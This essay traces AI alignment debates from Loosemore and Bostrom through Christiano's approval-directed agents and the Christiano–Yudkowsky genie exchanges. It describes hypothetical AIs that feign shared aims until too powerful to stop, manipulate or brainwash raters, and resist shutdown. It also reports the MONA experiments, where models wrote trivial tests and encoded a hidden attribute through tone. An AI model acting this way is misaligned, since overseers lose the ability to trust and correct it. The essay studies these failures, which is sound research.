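In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) turned his complaint into a general theory of where the stories came from. He said that people like Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had in mind a design he called "canonical logical AI". It stores its knowledge as statements whose parts have clear meanings, derives further statements from them, and chooses actions that maximise expected utility. He accused them of also assuming that this machine never doubts a conclusion it has reached, an assumption he called the "doctrine of logical infallibility".

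Loosemore argued that a superintelligent machine would know its own reasoning can fail, because its concepts have vague edges, its probabilities contain errors, and its conclusions may depend on where it had to cut a search short. Suppose its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error. According to Loosemore, the story makes sense only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. It would then have to accept both that it is fallible and that it must act as though it were not. He thought this contradiction would either cripple the machine or lead it to redesign itself.

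Loosemore's main evidence that anyone held the doctrine was a 2012 paper in which Muehlhauser and Louie Helm described a "Golem Genie", an immensely powerful being that recognises only precise rules and values. But a machine can follow a rule literally without being certain of its own reasoning. Muehlhauser and Helm described what the genie acts on, and did not suggest that its beliefs were fixed.

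Readers made much the same objection to the longer version that Loosemore published in 2015. One reader imagined an AI told to maximise benevolence as defined by a formula, B001. The AI works out that people would have preferred a different formula, B002, but it has no reason to switch because it is maximising B001.

Doubt about what its makers meant makes no difference to this machine, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the drip scores 100 by B001 and minus 1,000 by B002, and leaving people alone scores 10 by both. An AI that maximises B001 chooses the drip, 100 to 10, however sure it becomes that its makers meant B002. Now suppose another AI has the same beliefs, but its goal is to maximise whichever formula its makers meant. If it is 95% sure that they meant B001, the drip has an expected score of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45, and the AI still chooses it. If their protests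 reduce its confidence to 50%, the expected score drops to minus 450, and it leaves them alone.

Another reader suggested that Loosemore's real complaint was about an AI that treats its goal as infallible. Loosemore replied that the doctrine was only a label for the behaviour of going ahead with a plan despite massive evidence that it conflicts with the purpose of the AI's goal. Steve Omohundro had argued that AIs with almost any goal would try to gain resources and resist being switched off. Loosemore reported that Omohundro had accepted at the 2014 symposium that the doctrine was implicit in the machines he was discussing.

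A third reader noticed that the definition had shifted. The essay described a machine that does foolish things because it trusts its own conclusions. In the discussion, Loosemore described a machine that realises its actions are foolish but is compelled to take them anyway, and he agreed that this was very close to what he had meant. That largely removes the contradiction, because a machine can maximise B001 while recognising that its makers wanted something else.

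Loosemore then conceded that some planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour in the stories. He was not worried, because he expected that such a machine would have behaved just as senselessly throughout its development, and so would never have learned enough to outwit anyone. He had made the same argument in 2012. It is the strongest part of his case, because if the dopamine plan came from faulty reasoning, the same faults would probably show up everywhere else.

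But a machine with a wrong goal need not fail at everything, since being good at physics and strategy helps it achieve even a terrible goal. As with the smiley faces, there may not even be visible failures early on. A reader of Bensinger's essay gave the example of an AI whose goal is to have people press its reward button. It behaves well only until it is strong enough to turn all the matter it can reach into reward-button circuitry.

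### Checks and weak constraints

Loosemore's proposals for a safer design do not depend on his theory about infallibility. He wanted "checking code" that would step in at any hint of a mismatch between what the AI planned and what its programmers now said they intended. In his view, Yudkowsky's AI rewired its programmers' brains only because Yudkowsky had let efficiency override everything else. Loosemore thought it would be trivial to give efficiency a much lower priority.

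In Yudkowsky's example, rewiring scored higher on the goal itself, so the AI didn't need a separate wish for efficiency to choose it. A rule to ask first would still prevent the rewiring if the rule had absolute priority. But the designers would have to define what counts as a mismatch and as a genuine answer, because otherwise an AI could obey the rule by asking a misleading question and getting a "yes".

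Loosemore's more ambitious proposal was to change how the AI makes every decision. In what he called "swarm relaxation", knowledge and motives are spread over many small elements, most of which mean nothing on their own. The elements are connected by weak constraints, and each element keeps adjusting to its neighbours until the whole system settles into a state that satisfies as many constraints as possible. If such a system considered the dopamine drip, the idea that drugged people feel pleasure would count in favour of the plan. But no single badly written line could decide the matter, because the system would also weigh people's protests and everything it had learned about why they value their freedom.

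Loosemore pointed out that nobody had built a canonical logical AI with anything like human intelligence, while about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences already existed in the form of people. He predicted that a logical AI would recommend converting itself to the better design. The earlier objection applies to this prediction, because a machine that maximises B001 would accept a redesign only if it expected the new version to produce more B001.

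People are good evidence that a system of weak constraints can be intelligent and sensitive to context. They are weaker evidence that it would be safe with unlimited power, and Bensinger thought that most humans would do terrible harm in that position without intending to. Such a system settles according to the constraints it has, and an engineer could leave out the ones people care about or give them too little weight.

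When a reader asked what final goal he would give an AI, Loosemore suggested a long, vague and generous statement that warned against going to extremes, but he preferred to give no goal special status and to rely on the constraints instead. The reader answered that a safety feature has to be able to override the machine's ostensible purpose, as even an off switch does. The reader also gave perhaps the best diagnosis of the quarrel. One side assumed that a goal includes all its fine detail, so that "make humans happy" comes with a huge body of information about what that means. The other thought of a goal as a rough outline, with the details left open to investigation or to what people say. If somebody could build an AI with the second kind of goal, it would have a reason to listen to protests.

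Loosemore deserves some credit on design, because the systems that later became generally capable were neural networks, which are closer to his swarm than to his logical machine. But the smile classifier in Yudkowsky's example was also a neural network, so spreading knowledge over many elements does not by itself prevent a machine from learning the wrong thing.

### Bostrom's version

The best-known version of the reply to Loosemore's kind of objection is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who chose it. His examples, permanent grins and electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, resembled those that Hibbard's critics had used.

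Bostrom imagined a reader protesting that this is not what we meant, and that a superintelligence would surely know it. He agreed that it might. But its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code for that goal, so it would care about their meaning only as a means to that goal. For example, it might find out what they meant so it could pretend to share their aims until it was too powerful for them to stop.

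Bostrom's argument made the AI's understanding a possible danger rather than a reassurance, since the better an AI knows what its makers want, the better it can pretend to want the same thing. The argument applies only to an AI that already has a final goal of its own and plans far enough ahead to protect it. It does not establish how likely a given method of building AI is to produce such a system.

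### The dispute since 2023

By 2023 language models were giving sensible answers to questions about right and wrong, and people began to argue about what MIRI's writers had predicted. In October of that year the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that they had expected specifying a function that captures human values to be hard. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could judge outcomes roughly as well as an ordinary person, so he thought this part of the problem had proved easier than they had suggested. He said explicitly that he was not claiming they had predicted a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

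Others did make that accusation, and Yudkowsky rejected it in the note he added to the Outcome Pump story in May 2024. He said that if he had been writing about what AI could not do, he would have used an AI as his central example. In a later exchange with Barnett, he accepted that a perfect judge of outcomes might simplify some approaches, but said that nobody knew how to make an AI aim at anything in particular. Barnett replied that he should be able to make a narrow point about specifying values without defending a view of the whole problem.

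Bensinger's 2013 writing supports Yudkowsky on superintelligence. He said plainly that the genie should understand your meaning better than you do. But he also wrote that programming an AI to understand "Be Friendly!" fully seemed at least as difficult as programming friendliness into it. A reader at the time could reasonably have expected machines to understand ordinary instructions only late in their development, perhaps too late to correct them. In fact, they learned to do so while people could still retrain them and switch them off, so Barnett was right that something had gone better than these arguments suggested.

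Another critic complained that the slogan should have been that the genie *might not* care. Bensinger had shown that an AI could understand people and still pursue something else, but this critic thought people had used the argument as though it showed that this was highly likely. The criticism is fair, because neither the parable nor the seed argument contains an estimate of how often a serious attempt to make an AI care would fail.

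### Goals that nobody wrote by hand

The same critic said that Bensinger's argument does not apply to language models because it assumes a hand-coded utility function. This objection holds for the original seed argument, in which programmers must define friendliness before the machine can understand the word. It also holds for the B001 machine's complete indifference to protest, which follows from a fixed formula that nothing else in the machine can override. Loosemore's argument is limited in the same way, because the machine he called incoherent is a utility maximiser with that kind of fixed goal.

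The distinction between knowing and caring applies even without a formula, because a language model's readiness to act on what it understands still has to come from its training. In one way this is worse than B001, because the makers of a trained network cannot open it and read its goal. But the network already represents what people mean, which training can try to use, and the makers can retrain it if it behaves badly.

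Bensinger had also argued that the world readily rewards a machine for being cleverer, but that it is hard to reward one for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. Companies now routinely try to reward such answers. People rate a model's answers, and in a method that Anthropic calls constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles and its judgments help to train it. This has worked better than Bensinger's remark suggested it would. But the reward goes to answers that the judge considers good, so the reward-button example still applies. An AI that cares about people's intentions and one that cares only about the judge's verdict would behave the same way as long as the judge could tell good answers from bad ones.

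## Christiano's approval-directed agent, 2014

Loosemore and Bensinger argued about an AI that already had a goal. In 2014 Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether an AI needed a goal. People who hire an assistant look for someone capable who wants to help, without giving that person a complete statement of their values. Christiano tried to work out how a programmer could make a machine useful in the same way.

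### The steering problem

In a forum post, *The steering problem*, Christiano complained that AI safety research usually started with a vague question, such as how to make an AI do good things, and moved quickly to a narrow technical one. He thought that step involved most of the work and most of the chances to go wrong. He wanted a question that was fairly precise but still covered most of the original worry.

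In *The steering problem*, a 2014 document of which Arbital hosts a copy, Christiano asked whether programmers could use programs with human-level abilities to write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. He assumed that the human-level programs already existed and that the programmers could use them as black boxes, without looking inside. His benchmark was an imaginary person called Hugh. A question-answering program, for example, is "Hugh-level" if its judgements are never predictably worse than Hugh's. The program the programmers write is as useful as Hugh for some purpose if anyone who relies on Hugh for that purpose could switch to the program without much extra time, computation, human labour or side effects.

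Suppose a capable AI has to run an academic conference. Its makers could try to write down exactly what makes a conference good, but their requirements are so complex and varied that they might never finish. They could have it imitate successful organisers, but it could never outperform them, and it would probably do worse unless somebody told it which features of their work mattered and why. Or they could ask it to maximise their satisfaction with the conference, but a thorough evaluation would make the conference much more expensive, while a superficial one would produce a conference that was good only by superficial measures. Christiano observed that delegation is much easier when the person doing the job cares how it turns out.

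More intelligence would not obviously help. Christiano also imagined a box that could run any algorithm in a single step. The box would match Hugh at every task somebody could state precisely, but even with it, it was not clear how to write a program as useful as Hugh.

Christiano offered two ways to understand "well-motivated". The first required the program to be as useful as any human with the same abilities, whatever that person's motives. The second took the phrase in its ordinary sense, as someone motivated to help the user's project succeed. The second is more natural, but it doesn't specify what the user wants. It describes success and leaves the programmer to find a way to achieve it.

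An AI with human-level abilities would understand English, but people could not necessarily rely on just telling it what they want. Christiano considered an AI that works only for rewards. It would use its English to infer what people expected and when they would reward it, and act accordingly. Its understanding would serve only its pursuit of the reward, as in Bensinger's story of the genie. Christiano wanted programmers to be able to write code in terms of human concepts, so that an instruction would have its intended meaning. He admitted that nobody could yet say formally what it would mean for a program to acquire "the same" concepts as people.

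Another option was to give the AI no explicit goal and have it do what it predicts a helpful human would do. Such an AI could never be more useful than the person it copied, and it might be much less useful, because predicting people is difficult. If Alice tries to do what she thinks Bob would do, she may do worse than if she had used her own judgement, however clever Bob is. Christiano instead proposed that the AI make the choice it expects its human overseer to approve of most.

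### Rating actions instead of outcomes

He developed this idea in December 2014, in an essay that survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. An agent called Arthur works for Hugh, who is now the *overseer*, the person whose judgements direct it. Arthur makes each decision in two steps:

1. For each available action *a*, it estimates the rating Hugh would give *a* after thinking about it at length.
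2. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Arthur picks the action *a* that maximises E[R(*a*)], where R(*a*) is Hugh's rating and E means the average over Arthur's uncertainty about that rating. A goal-directed agent would instead maximise E[U(outcome of *a*)], where U is its utility function. If Arthur plays chess this way, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves would be more likely to win.

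An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Arthur's decisions are limited by whichever of them has the poorer judgement. Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to give any and can be elsewhere or oversee many agents at once. The imagined Hugh can take much longer over each decision than a real person could, and can have computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also judge very small steps, such as each choice about which chess positions to examine, and billions of these judgements could add up to a player much better than Hugh. Christiano also suggested that one such agent could help to oversee a more capable successor, an idea he later developed into iterated amplification.

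Hibbard's 2001 machine and Yudkowsky's brain-rewiring AI both had a reason to change the people who judged them. Christiano argued that Arthur would not have this reason, and gave an example when a reader pressed him. In the example, action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. With invented figures, Hugh normally rates X 0.5 and Y 0.6, and after X he would rate them 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that maximizes the score it actually receives chooses X, because doing X earns 0.7 and doing Y earns 0.6. Arthur compares the ratings that the same Hugh would give both actions, and so chooses Y whether or not Hugh has been influenced.

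This protection has a gap. If Arthur expected to do X, and X would change Hugh's mind so thoroughly that he came to prefer it, the expectation could be self-fulfilling. Christiano accepted this, and proposed making each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action didn't happen.

Christiano related his proposal to what Bostrom called *indirect normativity*, which means describing what is good by describing how to find it out. He had already tried to state such a goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He did not consider it an adequate solution, but as far as he knew it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. Such goals are difficult because they apply to whole futures. A person might have to become radically different and wiser before they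 could judge a future billions of years long, in societies stranger to us than ours would be to the first farmers.

Judging one action requires much less of an overseer. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, which Christiano wrote about a year after the first essay, includes an example with a diamond and two boxes, much like Yudkowsky's story about Fred. With enough reflection, people could learn which box holds the diamond. But to direct an AI's choice, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given what the AI knows. Christiano thought this made a large practical difference, because real people could make these judgments with help from existing AI systems, and engineers could use them as training data.

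### Why mistakes might be milder

Christiano expected that if Hugh felt apathetic and rated proposals carelessly, Arthur would do half-hearted work and Hugh would soon notice. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal would work against its users and have a reason to hide the error. If Arthur turned out to be smarter than Hugh expected, some of Arthur's intelligence would be wasted, which people could fix by trial and error.

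Arthur would also rewrite its reasoning or replace its overseer if Hugh approved. Programmers would therefore not have to get everything right in the first version, whereas in Bensinger's account of the seed AI they did. Christiano later gave the example of an AI that believes it could serve people better by continuing to run after they have told it to turn off. It shuts down if they would rate shutting down most highly.

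This is a good argument about lazy ratings, but ratings can also be systematically wrong. An AI that searches through enough actions may find some that Hugh likes only because he misunderstands them. One reader imagined a simulated copy of Hugh with a dial, and predicted that the search would find a description that brainwashed him into turning it all the way up. Christiano acknowledged a version of this problem in *Abstract approval-direction*. An AI trained on people's ratings may come to propose actions that distort a person's judgement as soon as the person sees them. He noted that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker, and Yudkowsky later raised his own objections.

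Christiano also considered what would happen if the programmers specified the wrong overseer. That person would have a motive to approve only of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would correct the error. Christiano thought this scenario unlikely, since a failed attempt to describe Hugh would probably not describe another intelligent person by accident. His argument seems reasonable if a programmer is writing a definition, but less so if a stranger can enter false ratings into Arthur's training data, which he also listed as a possibility.

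### "Turtles all the way down?"

Arthur has to think to predict Hugh's ratings, and that thinking might be goal-directed. If Arthur ran a calculation in order to make an accurate prediction, it would have a goal after all. Christiano answered that the internal decisions could be approval-directed too, so that Arthur would run the calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. He thought this might even make Arthur safer, since such an agent would not look for errors in Hugh's ratings to exploit.

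But then Arthur would need to predict Hugh's opinion of each step in its thinking, and each prediction would involve more steps. Christiano raised this infinite regress under the heading "Turtles all the way down?" He agreed that approval stops making sense at the lowest level. A program moves data from one register (a small store inside the processor) to another because that is the next instruction. It can't first check whether Hugh would approve, because checking would also require moving data between registers.

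He pointed out that the same is true of an agent with a goal. A chess program doesn't check whether each instruction will help it win. Its programmer chose the instructions, or a training process selected rules of thumb, because they tended to lead to good moves. In the same way, people could choose Arthur's instructions and rules of thumb because they led to actions Hugh approved of, and Arthur could follow them without thinking about approval.

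Christiano's answer solves a regress about how a decision gets made, which ends once some code simply runs. The specification regress is about what an instruction means, so it ends only if the code does what people meant, and the fact that the code runs is no assurance of that. His answer is compatible with Yudkowsky's remark that the AI is the code, because Christiano's regress stops at the code.

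The proposal as a whole has a better answer to the specification regress. Hugh already has a human listener's habits and sympathies, so Christiano had Arthur refer to him instead of trying to build them into the machine from nothing. One reader objected that Christiano had only moved the complexity of human values somewhere else, because people approve of actions for the sake of goals. Christiano replied that this was the point: he had moved it into Arthur's predictions of what Hugh would approve of.

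That makes the remaining specification much shorter, but somebody still has to write it. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano listed two terms that would need definitions, "the user" and "upon reflection". If the code picks out the wrong person or the wrong kind of reflection, Hugh's good sense won't help.

### Three ways to define approval

How much work this takes depends on which concepts the programmers and the machine share. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano considered three cases:

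- **Natural language.** The programmers have a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. They have it suppose that Hugh understands the situation and has a few hours to decide how good an action is on a scale from 0 to 1, and they ask what he would answer. The agent repeats the question for every action and takes the one with the highest expected answer.
- **Exact mathematics.** The system can judge only perfectly precise statements, such as whether a certain algorithm returns a certain output. The programmers then have to define Hugh and his reflection as an algorithm. Christiano had sketched definitions of this kind, but was hesitant about them.
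- **Labelled examples.** The system learns from ratings that Hugh has given. At each step, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating, and Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time, including one that Arthur didn't take.

In 2014 Christiano expected reality to fall between the first two cases. He was least comfortable with the third and would not have used it when the stakes were high. He later changed his mind about what to aim for. In notes added to the essay, he wrote that researchers could target systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network, and that these were closest to learning from examples.

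Yudkowsky's argument about smiles applies to the third case, because some of the rules that fit Hugh's ratings would track whatever is typed into the rating box instead of what Hugh thinks. Language models have since made the first case much more realistic. But they learned from examples, so the programmers still have to find out whether a model's answer is its best prediction of Hugh or something else that scored well in training.

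### The bridge

Even with a perfect definition of approval, Hugh could cause an accident by rating actions in the wrong way. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. The table adds a safe detour and invented, illustrative ratings.

| How Hugh rates | Safe crossing | Collapse | Detour | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for the detour |
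|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0 | 0 if the bridge would hold, 1 if it would collapse | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| By how good or bad the result is | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Under the first method, Hugh marks only the right answer, so a slightly longer journey and a fatal fall count as equally wrong. Arthur has to predict which answer Hugh will mark, so it picks the one most likely to be right and drives onto the bridge.

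With the second method, Arthur takes the detour. Christiano also suggested that Hugh could judge the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, and give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He thought Hugh should probably do both, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking.

The second method brings back part of what a utility function does. If Hugh had rated the detour 0.98, Arthur would have crossed, so Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay. He has to make this comparison only for the options he is rating, which is far easier than making it for every possible future. But he can still get it wrong, and nothing in Arthur's procedure would correct the mistake.

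### Experiments with approval

Christiano had no experiments in 2014. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method with what they called a similar conceptual target. The method was meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an AI scores well on the training measure without doing the task people intended. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff.

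In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions that lead to more reward later. Under MONA, training uses only the reward for the current step, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

In one of the three test settings, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass, so it scored well in training but badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model scored lower in training but did better on the good tests.

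In another setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text. The researchers set up the data so that knowing the nationality gave a perfect score. The ordinary model, unlike the MONA model, learned to signal the nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

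The result most relevant to Christiano's proposal came when the researchers changed how they produced the approval. Instead of using a forecast, they had a fixed model finish the task and used its score. The hidden nationality came back, because the summary's tone could influence the fixed model too. This is good evidence that it matters whether the overseer rates the action or its results, at least in small tasks designed to show the difference.

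The experiments also confirm MONA's limits. It does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever is rating its current action. Farquhar and colleagues also expected the agent to miss brilliant plans that an overseer would not understand. Their example was Move 37, which baffled top players when the program AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Christiano had described the same drawback using chess.

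In these tests the overseer's approval was often simple or exact, while a real system would have to learn it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned approval in the third setting, a small grid in which an agent can block a camera and collect its reward twice. In the original project's reference results, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time, and MONA with exact approval led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training. The absence of hacking is also little evidence that learned approval is safe, because the agent mostly failed at its task.

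### An AI that knows we are mistaken

All of Christiano's designs treat human judgement as a black box. They define the right action by what people would do or say under suitable conditions, regardless of their reasons. In Arbital's *The state of the steering problem*, he contrasted this with a white-box approach, which would examine how a person reached a decision and try to infer what they really wanted. Under the black-box approach, a judgement is mistaken if the person would change it after enough thought and explanation, whereas under the white-box approach it is mistaken if something went wrong in the process that produced it.

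Christiano found the white-box approach intuitively more promising, but could not see how to make it work even in principle. He did not know what algorithm, given a perfect model of a person and unlimited time, could identify one of their statements as an error.

Christiano admitted a clear disadvantage of the black-box approach, that an AI might "know" we are making a mistake and still not care. Suppose Hugh relies on an outdated table of medicine doses and would not discover this in the few hours he has to think. Arthur has read the new table, but it predicts that Hugh would approve of the old dose, so it gives that one. This invented case is much less alarming than Bensinger's genie, since Arthur has no plans of its own and Hugh would probably accept a correction if he heard one. But Arthur will offer the correction only if it expects Hugh to rate that highly. Its knowledge of what Hugh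 wants for the patient affects its choice only through the predicted rating.

Christiano also worried that an agent trained by reward might turn out, at a crucial moment, to care about something other than its reward. Defining approval well would not prevent this. Like Soares, he supported the worry by comparing such agents to people shaped by evolution.

He was nevertheless more optimistic than he had expected. He described his approaches as mostly common sense, and as "in some sense an evasion" of questions such as "What do we really want?", which people would have to answer eventually. He thought there was a good chance of evading these questions for now and returning to them when they seemed less exotic. This would only work if people could still correct their AI systems in the meantime, even when the systems knew more than they did.

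## Christiano and Yudkowsky on learning what the user wants, 2015 to 2017

Christiano could put off the question of what people really want only if an AI predicted its overseer well and stayed open to correction in the meantime. Yudkowsky doubted that training alone would make it do either. They argued about this mostly in comments on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained problems in AI safety. One surviving copy of the main discussion leaves out the commenters' names, but Yudkowsky (2015) signed a long comment, dated 31 December, that quotes and answers Christiano's claims, which makes it clear who wrote the other comments.

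### Levels of "do what I mean"

In Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, Yudkowsky divided "do what I mean" into levels according to how much an AI understands about its users. He illustrated several of them with an AI that people have told to cure cancer:

1. **No understanding of intentions.** The AI knows only the task. It may propose a plan that removes the cancer but kills the patient, and its users have to notice this and veto the plan.
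2. **Do What You Don't Know I Dislike.** The AI has a general idea of what matters to people, including health. It plans to seal any blood vessels it cuts, so its users need fewer rounds of questions before they approve.
3. **Do What You Know I Understood.** The AI also models what its users believe, and tells them when it expects a plan to turn out differently from what they expect.
4. **Do What I Know I Mean.** The AI has a psychological model of its users, which it might build by reading what people write online. It guesses that they want the cancer cured because they want the patient to be healthier.
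5. **Do What I Don't Know I Mean.** The AI notices when some further piece of knowledge might change its users' minds. Unless they trust its model of them a great deal, it should warn them instead of acting on its guess.
6. **Extrapolated volition.** The AI does what it thinks its users, or everyone, would have told it to do if they were as intelligent as it is.

In the example of the outdated medicine table, an agent at the fifth level would have told Hugh about the new table. The sixth level is close to Yudkowsky's own 2004 proposal.

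People have less to check at each higher level, but more can go wrong. An AI that makes its own plans from a model of what people want has a very complicated goal, which is harder to train and easier to break. An accurate model of its users would also help it deceive them if something else had gone wrong. Yudkowsky thought it might be safer for the AI to use its understanding only to flag problems in plans from a simpler process.

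He also warned of a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", where the AI is right so often that its users stop checking. They might be tempted to let it do whatever it thinks they meant, even though this works only 99% of the time, not 99.999999%. At a thousand requests a day, a 99% success rate means ten mistakes a day, while 99.999999% means one in about 270 years. Teitelman's users could go for coffee while DWIM repaired their programs because they could nearly always undo a bad repair, but Yudkowsky had in mind plans that nobody could undo.

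### Genies and act-based agents

Bostrom used the word *genie* for an AI that carries out a series of orders, each limited in scope, and *sovereign* for one that pursues long-term goals on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad abilities like a person's) gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. A genie can ask questions before and during a task, it needs only enough power for that task, and the task comes to an end. Explaining how to cure cancer without side effects would be hard, but perhaps less hard than explaining everything people value. Even so, the hope is only to reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and the people giving the orders would be continually tempted to misuse their power.

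Christiano preferred what he called *act-based agents*, a name he credited to Yudkowsky. On Arbital, Christiano used it for three kinds of learner: an approval-directed agent like Arthur, an imitator that takes the action its user would tell it to take, and a learner that takes the action its user would prefer. All of them serve the user's short-term preferences. For example, someone whose machine is playing chess might think that castling looks best, want to keep a bishop, want to win the game, hope that winning earns respect for their research team, and want a fulfilling life. An act-based agent serves the preferences near the start of that list and leaves the rest to its user.

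These preferences can still be carefully considered. A later explanation, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. AlphaZero's short-term preference is the move it would choose at a glance, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a very long search. An act-based agent aims to do what its user would want done next if the user had thought about it that thoroughly.

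Yudkowsky saw an important difference between an act-based agent and a genie. A genie's users work out for themselves which short-term goals will lead to a good future. As he understood Christiano, an act-based agent would have to reproduce that reasoning to predict which actions its users would approve of. Christiano replied that the only difference seemed to be whether people supplied the short-term goal or the AI learned the goal they would have supplied. He thought that requiring people to give actual orders added little safety and had major drawbacks.

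The burden came from having to involve people in every decision of any length. To decide well, people would need advice from other AI systems, which would need human decisions of their own. If every decision depended on ten others, for example, people would have to make 1,000 decisions at the third layer. Christiano also doubted that the genie could avoid predicting people, because an AI can't follow an order to do no harm unless it can tell what its user would consider harmful.

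Yudkowsky thought some parts of what people want were much easier to learn than others. A cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would try not to change anything unnecessarily, and would report any large effects it expected so that people could check them. He thought there was a better than even chance that an AI that needed no such checks would be much harder to build.

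He admitted that a naive version of this caution could lead the AI to use the whole universe to minimise its "impact". Readers had raised much the same problem about an AI told to affect the world as little as possible. But a genie that reports its plans can make many needless checks and still be useful, so its idea of a large effect can be cruder than a full account of harm.

### The pseudo-genie

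Christiano tried to make the comparison precise by turning a genie into the most similar act-based agent he could. He assumed a genie that behaves safely when people are involved. His *pseudo-genie* works the same way, except when the original would consult a person or give one a chance to intervene. It then consults the person only occasionally, and otherwise predicts the person's response and acts as if it had received it.

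Christiano made two claims about this machine. The weak claim was that it would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too. The strong claim was that, if the person behaved sensibly, an inaccurate prediction would have to be "obviously and badly wrong" to cause a catastrophe. The strong claim is more reassuring, since nobody expected perfect predictions. He gave one exception, in which the AI might make predictions that looked absurd to everyone else because it believed it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the person.

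In his comment of 31 December, Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim but thought real systems would fail at the prediction step. He also pointed out that people may respond differently when the earlier conversation took place only inside the machine. Someone whom the pseudo-genie first consults at the hundredth question has no memory of the previous 99, and may miss a problem they would have seen developing if a genie had asked them every question.

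His main objection to the strong claim was that "obviously" means obvious to a human. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red", and the person shouts that red is nothing like white. The mistake seems ridiculous to the person, but the prediction was reasonable given what the AI had seen.

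The balls represent parts of human judgement that earlier examples don't settle. One of Yudkowsky's examples was people's reluctance to give everything away to a blackmailer. An AI could have a different attitude to blackmail and, however long it thought, find no reason to change it. More intelligence would help it draw conclusions from the first nine barrels but wouldn't let it see into the tenth. Yudkowsky concluded that people should stay involved in exactly these cases.

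The example shows that an error obvious to us can still be hard for a machine to avoid, but not which questions are like the tenth barrel. The blackmail case could plausibly be one. It is much less plausible that whether people want to stay alive is one, because almost everything they do is evidence about it.

Yudkowsky also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose a person has an independent 1% chance of making some important remark in each round of orders. In any single round, they most likely won't make it, so a pseudo-genie that always acts on the most likely response will never take the remark into account. Over 100 rounds, however, the person would make it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

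Christiano had already suggested a classifier that would help with this, trained to spot any instruction with even a 1% chance of drawing a strong objection from a person. The pseudo-genie also consults a real person from time to time. If it did so in one round out of 100, it would ask about 10,000 times in a million rounds, giving people many chances to notice the kind of gradual decline Yudkowsky feared. But they would have to recognise the problem before it did permanent damage, and without having seen the rounds in between.

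### Whether a wrong prediction is a catastrophe

These examples reflected a disagreement about what happens when an AI misunderstands people. Christiano expected such errors but thought most of them would be harmless. He worried about an AI intelligently pursuing an alien goal. He argued that misunderstanding human values need not lead to this, provided the AI correctly takes human values to be whatever humans want. An AI aiming at whatever people want, under that description (later called the *de dicto* reading), might temporarily do things they didn't quite want, just as it might make mistakes about anything else.

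Christiano gave the example of a pseudo-genie that predicts the instructions he would give. He fully expected that, except in exceptional circumstances, it would not predict an instruction that foreseeably led to his death. He thought this did not require a subtle account of human values or of the word "dying". He asked whether Yudkowsky disagreed, and Yudkowsky answered "Yes!"

Yudkowsky's reason was that early genies would predict poorly. For later ones, he did not accept that every fatal outcome would involve a prediction error. He wrote that a design that did important, useful work and could kill its users only through a factual mistake would in principle fully solve the problem of Friendly AI. He thought Christiano was assuming he had such a design before he had produced one.

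Yudkowsky suggested instead that the AI might correctly predict that its user would say yes to a plan that kills them. If part of the system searches hard for plans that people approve of, it may find an extreme one that they would approve of by mistake. He expected that Christiano would respond to each example by adding a feature to prevent it, and that he himself would find a new problem each time.

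The danger depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose that one plan in a million is a disaster that the user would mistakenly rate above every good plan. An AI that predicts the orders people normally give will almost never propose one of these plans. An AI that rates a billion plans will find about a thousand of them and choose one. Ryan Carey, a reader on Arbital, likewise wrote that actions close to those people usually take may well be good, but that an optimiser could still find catastrophic exceptions.

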